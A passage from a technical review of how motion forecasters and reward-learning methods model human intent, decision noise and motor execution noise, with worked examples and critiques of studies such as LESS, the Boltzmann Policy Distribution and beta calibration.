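Suppose two components, a left turn and a straight path, are equally likely and far apart at three time steps. The first formula assigns a probability of one-half to staying on the left-turn path at all three steps. The second draws a new component at each step, which lowers this probability to one-eighth, the same as for jumping to the straight path and back. The main measures in the comparison depend only on where a path ends, so they would not penalize such jumps. Ordinary Gaussians also performed poorly in preliminary tests, and the final model uses a distribution with an adjustable shape.

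Other forecasters generate movements step by step, without a separate level for intent. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, treated forecasting like language modeling: their model predicts a sequence of motion tokens, which are small movements from a fixed list, as a language model predicts words. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used this design at Waymo with 447,000 hours of driving. Their model predicts eight road users together:

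p(A₁, …, A_T | scene) = Π p(Aₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, scene),

where Aₜ contains everyone's movements at time t. If the first few tokens start a left turn, later tokens that continue it become more probable. A researcher can still sample many futures and group them by destination afterward, but the model has no variable that stands for the driver's goal.

*NavWM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a model for robot navigation, keeps the split more clearly. It uses the terms intent uncertainty and control uncertainty, and follows TNT in choosing a target with a softmax and then predicting a path to it. NavWM proposes paths for the robot itself instead of forecasting other people's. It generates images of what the robot's camera would see along each proposed path, and uses them to select one.

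When Mei and colleagues picked proposals at random, anchors were hardly more accurate than a Gaussian mixture, with an average path error of 0.85 compared with 0.88. When the model used the generated images to choose, the errors were 0.36 with anchors and 0.79 with the mixture, because the anchors produced much more varied proposals to choose from. NavWM does not learn a variance for its paths, so the improvement comes from having distinct targets, not from measuring execution noise.

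### Inferring a goal and how directly someone heads there

The learned forecasters do not estimate how erratically a particular person moves. Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, infer this at the same time as the person's goal, without training on past trajectories. They assume that someone at x who is heading for goal g steps to x′ with probability

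P(x′ | x, g) ∝ exp(−α [d(x, x′) + d(x′, g) − d(x, g)]),

where d is the length of the shortest route between two points. The expression in brackets is the extra distance that the step adds to the journey. A high α means that the person goes almost straight to the goal, and a low α means that they wander.

Suppose someone walking across open ground to a distant goal can step one meter forward, back, left or right. A step forward adds nothing to the total length of the journey, a step sideways adds about 1 m, and a step back adds 2 m. With α = 1, the person steps forward 53% of the time, and with α = 4, 96% of the time.

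The value of α affects how an observer should interpret a turn. If the person steps sideways, directly toward a second goal, the odds in favor of that goal grow by a factor of exp(α), which is about 2.7 for α = 1 and 55 for α = 4. The same step could be ordinary wandering if α = 1 and strong evidence of a new destination if α = 4.

Yin and colleagues' method keeps a probability for every goal and, for each goal, a distribution over α. It also assumes a small probability that the goal changes at each step. After each movement, it uses Bayes' rule to update the goal probabilities and the α distributions together.

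They tested the method on 500 simulated journeys across a map with obstacles and 45 possible goals. The goal changed every 30 to 100 steps, and each stretch had its own α between 0.1 and 30. The next table compares the full method with versions that assumed a fixed goal, a fixed α of 4, or both.

| Method | Average probability given to the true goal | Correct predictions of position |
|---|---|---|
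| Fixed goal, fixed α | 0.17 | 33% |
| Fixed goal, inferred α | 0.16 | 34% |
| Changing goal, fixed α | 0.31 | 55% |
| Changing goal, inferred α | 0.34 | 61% |

Most of the improvement came from allowing the goal to change. Inferring α helped only when the goal could also change, because a fixed-goal method can only treat a change of destination as wandering. The benefit for intent inference was small, from 0.31 to 0.34, and may depend on the fixed α used for comparison, since the true values averaged about 15. The simulated movers also followed exactly the rule the method assumes.

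This method separates changes of goal from irregular movement, but α reflects any departure from the shortest route, not just motor noise, because it is the rationality parameter of a Boltzmann model applied to single steps. Stopping to look in a shop window, stepping around a puddle and walking unsteadily all lower it. The goals also have no rewards, and in the tests a person who changed goals was equally likely to switch to any of the others.

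Yin and colleagues also predicted the paths of real pedestrians 4.8 seconds ahead in five public scenes, with average errors of 0.34 to 0.46 m. Three learned models had average errors of 0.54 to 1.47 m over 20 predictions each, but the best of a model's 20 predictions usually had a smaller error than Yin and colleagues' average.

Comparing the averages may not be fair. Yin and colleagues' results varied by only about 0.01 m between repetitions, which suggests that each prediction was the mean of many simulated paths. A mean tends to have a smaller error than a single random path, even if both come from the same correct distribution, and the random path's expected squared error is twice as large. The pedestrians' true goals were also unknown, so this test could not measure intent inference.

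In eight further trials, a flying drone or a four-legged robot headed for goals that an experimenter changed along the way. The method identified the new goals quickly, but the machines were meant to follow the shortest route, so the trials did not test it on the irregularities of human movement.

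## Learning rewards from robot demonstrations: Boltzmann models and their repairs

A person can teach a robot by demonstrating a task, for example by guiding its arm by hand. If the robot infers the person's reward function from the demonstrations, it can pursue the same aims in situations the person never showed it. Most methods for inferring the reward function use a Boltzmann model with no separate term for execution noise. Researchers have repaired several faults in that model, and some of the repairs also account for some effects of execution noise.

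### Counting similar paths once

The Boltzmann model favors whichever side of an obstacle has more near-identical paths. Bobu and colleagues correct this with a model called LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), which divides each trajectory's weight by the number of trajectories like it:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / D(ξ).

D(ξ) sums the similarity between ξ and every available trajectory. Similarity falls off as a Gaussian function of the difference in features, such as length or distance from an obstacle. If one path goes left and three near-duplicates go right, all equally good, D is 1 for the left path and about 3 for each right path. The weights are then 1, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓, so the chance of going left stays at 50%.

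In a test with people, 40 participants saw a grid with one good path on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5% chose the left one. Another 37 people saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, and 41% went left. For this second group, the Boltzmann model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. Only the Boltzmann prediction differed significantly from the observed 41%.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because both predictions depend on the 47.5%, which the test treated as exact. The margin of error allows the true share of people who prefer the left path when there are only two to be 60%. In that case, the Boltzmann model would have predicted 33% and LESS 60%, and the Boltzmann prediction would have been closer to the observed result. Participants also chose from drawn paths in a web browser, so the study tested a model of choice and did not measure how accurately people move.

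For reward inference, the correction changes how much an observer learns from each demonstration. If a demonstration resembles many other good paths, the Boltzmann model gives it a low probability under any reward that favors it, so the observer learns too little from it. The observer learns too much from an unusual demonstration. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, whichever model had generated the demonstrations, LESS or Boltzmann, recovered the reward better. These results show that inference improves when the observer's model matches the demonstrator, but they don't show which model describes people better.

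Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint robot arm carrying a coffee mug, keeping the mug close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. Such an arm has too many possible paths to list, so the observer compares each demonstration with a random sample of paths. The researchers repeated the inference with ten different samples and measured how much the results varied. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but there was no difference with 300 or 1,000. When they combined all 12 people's demonstrations, its results were less consistent. The test could not measure accuracy, because the people's true rewards were unknown and even a method that ignored the demonstrations would have been perfectly consistent.

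LESS can model an unsteady hand less accurately than the Boltzmann model does. Suppose a person tries to move in a straight line, and at each of ten points the hand strays by an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The squared errors add up to 10 on average, and the total is below 2 on only 0.4% of reaches, because nearly all ten errors would have to be small. A Boltzmann model with a reward of minus half this total reproduces the distribution of errors exactly. Nearly perfect paths are rare under this model, even though they have the highest rewards, because there are far more imperfect ones.

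If LESS uses the total as its feature for comparing paths, it cancels out the effect of imperfect paths being more numerous. With a narrow measure of similarity, it predicts a total below 2 on 63% of reaches. An observer who saw totals averaging 10 would then infer that the person cares about straying only a fifth as much as the observer would infer with the Boltzmann model. The arm study used a feature of this kind, the sum of squared velocities, to measure efficiency. Bobu and colleagues mention the option of comparing whole trajectories instead of features, which would avoid the problem.

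### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann model also wrongly treats a person's mistakes as unrelated to one another. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give the example of someone who walks to work by a slightly longer route four days in a row. If the observer knows the reward and can't revise it, the Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day.

Their alternative applies the exponential rule to policies instead of trajectories. A person has a policy π with probability

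P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward the policy earns on average. The person then keeps the same policy, so each action is evidence about the next one.

In a version with two habits, suppose 73% of people usually take the short route, 27% usually take the long one, and everyone follows their habit on 90% of days. Before seeing a particular person walk, an observer should give the long route a probability of 32%. After seeing them take it once, the observer should raise that to 72%, and after four times, to almost 90%.

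Real tasks have far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore train a neural network to turn random vectors into policies that earn high reward and differ from one another. They simulate thousands of games with these policies, then train a second network on the games to predict a player's next action from all of the player's earlier actions.

They tested this on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model was no better than random guessing at predicting the players' actions. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on other people's games, although its only human data came from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

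The researchers also trained robot partners with each model and paired them with a simulated person. Partners trained with the new model scored higher than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Surprisingly, giving a partner a memory of the person's earlier actions made little difference, so adapting to the individual's habits does not explain the higher scores.

This approach can represent some errors that neither λ nor σ covers, such as the overconfident darts player's repeated poor choice of target. It could also represent a hand that always lands 1 cm to the left. But it does not distinguish these two errors, and because the policy stays fixed, it can't model a slow drift like the one van Beers and colleagues found along their line-shaped targets. It also does not make errors grow with the size of the motor command. Tests in *Overcooked* could not reveal these gaps because players choose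 from six discrete actions and rarely need precise hand movements.

Laidlaw and Dragan worked with a known reward and left reward inference to future work. Accounting for habits could change that inference substantially. Suppose an observer is unsure which of two routes a person prefers, and a single choice favors one answer by 2.7 to 1. Under the Boltzmann model, four identical choices favor that answer by 2.7⁴, or about 55 to 1. If the person instead chose a habit once and has followed it since, all four choices together favor that answer by only 2.7 to 1.

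### How accurate does the model of the person need to be?

No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much small mistakes in the model distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the distortion can be large. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they construct a hypothetical person whose behavior is as close as we like to the observer's model, but whose reward the observer infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible value.

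The construction is artificial. It changes the person's behavior only at the exact actions in the demonstrations and makes those actions the most likely ones, while almost identical actions stay improbable. Under a smoothness condition, Hong and colleagues prove a much more reassuring result:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL(π*‖π̃).

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred reward parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ*. The right side contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behavior π* and the observer's model π̃, averaged over the situations the person encounters. If the divergence falls to a quarter of its value, the upper bound on the distance halves.

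The condition requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downward as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues think many natural biases satisfy this condition, though they give a simple navigation task that violates it.

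Execution noise can violate it too. In the example with two cups, let p be the probability that the person chooses the right cup, and q the observer's probability for that cup after seeing where the hand lands. As the difference in value between the cups changes, the log-likelihood of the landing point has a second derivative of

λ²[q(1 − q) − p(1 − p)].

If the landing point makes the target obvious, q is close to 0 or 1 and the expression is negative, as the theorem requires. But when the unsteady hand landed at 4 cm, p was 0.98 and q was 0.82, which makes the expression positive. The guarantee as stated therefore doesn't apply to this person. A steady hand would rarely land at such an ambiguous point, so the violation would matter less.

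Even where the guarantee applies, it is useful only if the model error is small. With the true difference of 2 points and the β of 0.125 that fits the unsteady hand, the single-noise model predicts that the person chooses the right cup 56% of the time, when the real figure is 98%.

Hong and colleagues simulated people who misjudged how their actions worked, cared too much about immediate rewards or were still learning the task. In every case, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also collected demonstrations of *Lunar Lander* from ten people, who often crashed because they did not allow enough for gravity, and trained a network to imitate the group. As they shifted the observer's model from near-perfect play toward this imitation, its estimate of where the player wanted to land steadily improved.

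None of these tests isolated motor noise. In some of the simulated grids, the agent moved in the wrong direction 30% of the time, which resembles a slip of the hand. But the observer's data included the action the agent had chosen as well as where it ended up, whereas someone observing a human arm normally sees only the result.

### Estimating β

Researchers often set β to a convenient value such as 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it is worth estimating β instead. They asked for feedback on tasks with known rewards and chose the β that best explained it. They then used this β to infer unknown rewards and measured how much reward a robot would lose by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one.

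When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than β = 1 if the people made many mistakes. Setting β too high did far more damage than setting it too low, because a mistake that loses the person Δ points has a probability of at most exp(−βΔ) under the true reward. For a 2-point loss, this limit is 14% at β = 1 but only 0.005% at β = 5. An observer with too high a β will therefore prefer almost any other reward function that makes the mistake look sensible. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any β.

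Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases, including short-sightedness, but not when people overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best β for those people varied between reward functions, so a value fitted on the calibration tasks was a poor guide to the new reward function.

Execution noise causes the same difficulty. Suppose a miss costs k points per squared centimeter and the hand scatters with standard deviation σ. To match the scatter, the single-noise model needs

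β = 1/(2kσ²).

For σ = 2 cm, this is 0.125 when k = 1 and 0.031 when k = 4. The hand is equally steady in both tasks, but the β from one would be too high or too low by a factor of four in the other. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary with the person's situation, which could help if some positions are harder to move from than others. β still would not depend on the penalty for a miss unless the situation includes that penalty.

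### What happens with shaky demonstrations

The asymmetry that Ghosal and colleagues found suggests using a low β for someone with an unsteady hand. In the two-cup example, the person chooses cups with λ = 2, so an observer might estimate β = 2 from choices on a screen and then apply it to reaches that scatter by 2 cm. Under the single-noise model, a landing point 2 cm off center would be only 1/3,000 as likely as the center, while the correct ratio for this hand is 0.61. An observer who saw the hand land there would probably conclude that the person likes that spot.

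Fitting β to the scatter gives 0.125 and avoids this mistake, but the observer then learns very little from the choice of cup. Suppose the observer is deciding whether the right cup is worth 2 points more or 2 points less than the left. One clear reach for the right cup should favor "2 points more" by 55 to 1. With β = 0.125, it favors that answer by only 1.3 to 1, so the observer needs 16 such reaches to become as confident.

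With enough reaches, the observer will identify the better cup, so a robot that only has to fetch one will fetch the better one. The robot may go wrong when it has to trade off the choice of cup against precision, because this β inflates the right cup's advantage from 2 points to 32. The robot would then rather grasp the right cup 5 cm off center than the left cup perfectly, although the person would accept an error of no more than 1.4 cm.

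Ghosal and colleagues' study of seven people came close to this problem. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions in a grid world. Comparisons only required saying which of two paths was better, while demonstrations were harder because the researchers had made the controls slippery. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. The researchers did not compare the fitted β with a model of the slipping.

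Comparisons barely depend on motor skill, so they may be a practical solution for people who can't move precisely. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, a well-chosen comparison was also more informative than a demonstration at low β, even when β was the same for both.

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, use comparisons to personalize assistive devices. Their method estimates the user's reward function together with a β that describes only how consistently the user compares outcomes. A separate model predicts the outcome of each device setting, so the method doesn't have to treat variation in a setting's outcome as inconsistency in the user's judgment. So far, they have tested it only on simulated users whose execution and judgment both varied randomly.

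### Hierarchical plans are still decisions

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models people as choosing between familiar multi-step plans as well as single actions. The model therefore has two levels, but not two kinds of noise. For example, a taxi driver headed somewhere near their workplace might drive to the workplace first because they know that route well, even if it isn't the shortest. An observer who considered only single turns might conclude that the driver enjoys the streets along the way.

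The probability of choosing plan o in state s is a softmax of its long-term value:

P(o | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, o)).

The observer sees only the actions, not the plans, so the likelihood sums over every sequence of plans that could have produced the actions. This resembles the sum over hidden targets in the two-level model.

In a simulated taxi task, the observer saw five journeys but was not given the driver's plans. The hierarchical method gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while a standard Boltzmann method gave it less than 0.03. The simulated driver planned exactly as the hierarchical method assumed.

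Cundy and Filan also used records of *Wikispeedia*, a game in which players click links to get from one Wikipedia article to another. The method had to use a player's first few clicks to distinguish the player's real destination from another article that was equally far away. Adding plans for reaching well-known articles raised average accuracy from 62% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. An earlier method with hand-designed features did better.

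In this model, a person can also carry out a plan imperfectly, with a separate rationality parameter for the steps. Cundy and Filan set it to 3 for *Wikispeedia*, compared with 0.4 for choosing between plans. But this adds a second source of decision noise, because it makes a player more likely to click a slightly worse link than a much worse one, however close together the links are on the screen. Execution noise would make the player more likely to click a neighboring link by accident, whatever it led to. The data also did little to constrain the parameter for steps, since any value well above the one for plans fitted about equally well.

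### Copying noisy demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a robot to copy the demonstrator's actions without learning a reward. Cao and colleagues tested one such method on demonstrations with some of the most realistic motor noise in the field. The noise drifts over time, grows with the size of the action, includes short bursts that imitate sudden corrections, and fades toward the end of each task. They made sure that every noisy demonstration still succeeded.

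Their policy first predicts the slow components of a movement, then uses them to predict the fast ones. The table shows success rates on two sets of ten simulated tasks for this policy and for two versions that predict all the components at once. The researchers trained each policy on demonstrations with different amounts of noise but tested it without added noise.

| Policy | Set A: none | Set A: small | Set A: large | Set B: none | Set B: small | Set B: large |
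|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, then fast | 97.0% | 92.0% | 87.5% | 94.0% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| All at once | 95.5% | 85.5% | 81.5% | 96.0% | 81.5% | 72.5% |
| All at once, with diffusion | 92.5% | 78.5% | 73.0% | 94.0% | 77.5% | 63.8% |

Predicting the slow components first clearly made the policy more robust. Cao and colleagues attribute this to execution noise mainly affecting the fast components, while the slow ones carry the intention. Their noise formula doesn't quite fit this explanation. At the higher noise level, the correlation ρ between successive drift errors is 0.6 to 0.9. Without the bursts and the changes in size, 71% to 93% of the drift's variance would be in the slowest 30% of frequencies, roughly the part the policy treats as slow. The robustness may therefore come from learning the two parts in a helpful order rather than from separating intention from noise.

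In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) try to repair the demonstrations before learning from them. They look for unusual states and actions and treat the more typical half of each as clean. They then train diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step, to restore a suspect action from its state or a suspect state from its action. If both are suspect, they discard the pair.

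In a simulated task where a robot had to pick up an object, restoration raised the success rate of ordinary imitation from 44% to 91%. The improvement was smaller for pushing an object (68% to 80%) and for rotating a block in a robotic hand (46% to 52%). An earlier method that gives suspect data less weight reached 53% on the pick-up task, even with five policies working together. That rate fell to 33% when the method treated only 40% of the data as clean instead of 50%.

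The demonstrations came from trained software agents, and the researchers added independent Gaussian errors to a random 20% or 40% of the states and actions. These errors stand out because the data around them are clean. A hand that drifts for a second produces a run of plausible positions, which would be much harder to detect as noise. Adding noise to the states also imitates faulty sensors, which cause errors in the observer's data rather than in the person's behavior. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, treat observation errors separately, with an observer who relies partly on sound to work out what a patrolling robot is doing.

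Neither Cao and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues estimate what the demonstrator values. Their success rates show that a robot can learn a task from imperfect examples when the researchers already know what counts as success. If a person always set a cup near the edge of a table, a policy that copied them well would do the same, whether the person preferred that spot or couldn't reach any farther.

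### The missing comparison

A limited search found no study that fitted a two-level model and a single-noise model to the same demonstrations and compared the rewards they recovered. One may exist, since some related methods address parts of the problem. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes deliberately suboptimal demonstrations from optimal ones corrupted by noise. It assumes that the cost is the sum of a state-dependent part and a control-dependent part in order to recover the intention behind the corrupted demonstrations. *VILD* (2019), a method for learning from demonstrations of varying quality, cites research on execution noise in human movement.

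The closest evidence on reward recovery comes from a simulation by Schultheis and colleagues, but it compared only models of execution noise, and its simulated people had no decision noise.

A direct test could build on Ghosal and colleagues' calibration. An experimenter would give people known rewards for delivering one of several objects and for placing it precisely, then record them guiding a robot arm. Each person would also trace a marked path so that their execution noise could be measured separately. The experimenter would give both models one of the rewards to fix the scale and compare their estimates of the rest. The models should also predict what the same people do when precision earns a larger reward, because a β fitted to the original scatter would then be wrong even if the people's execution noise and preferences had not changed.
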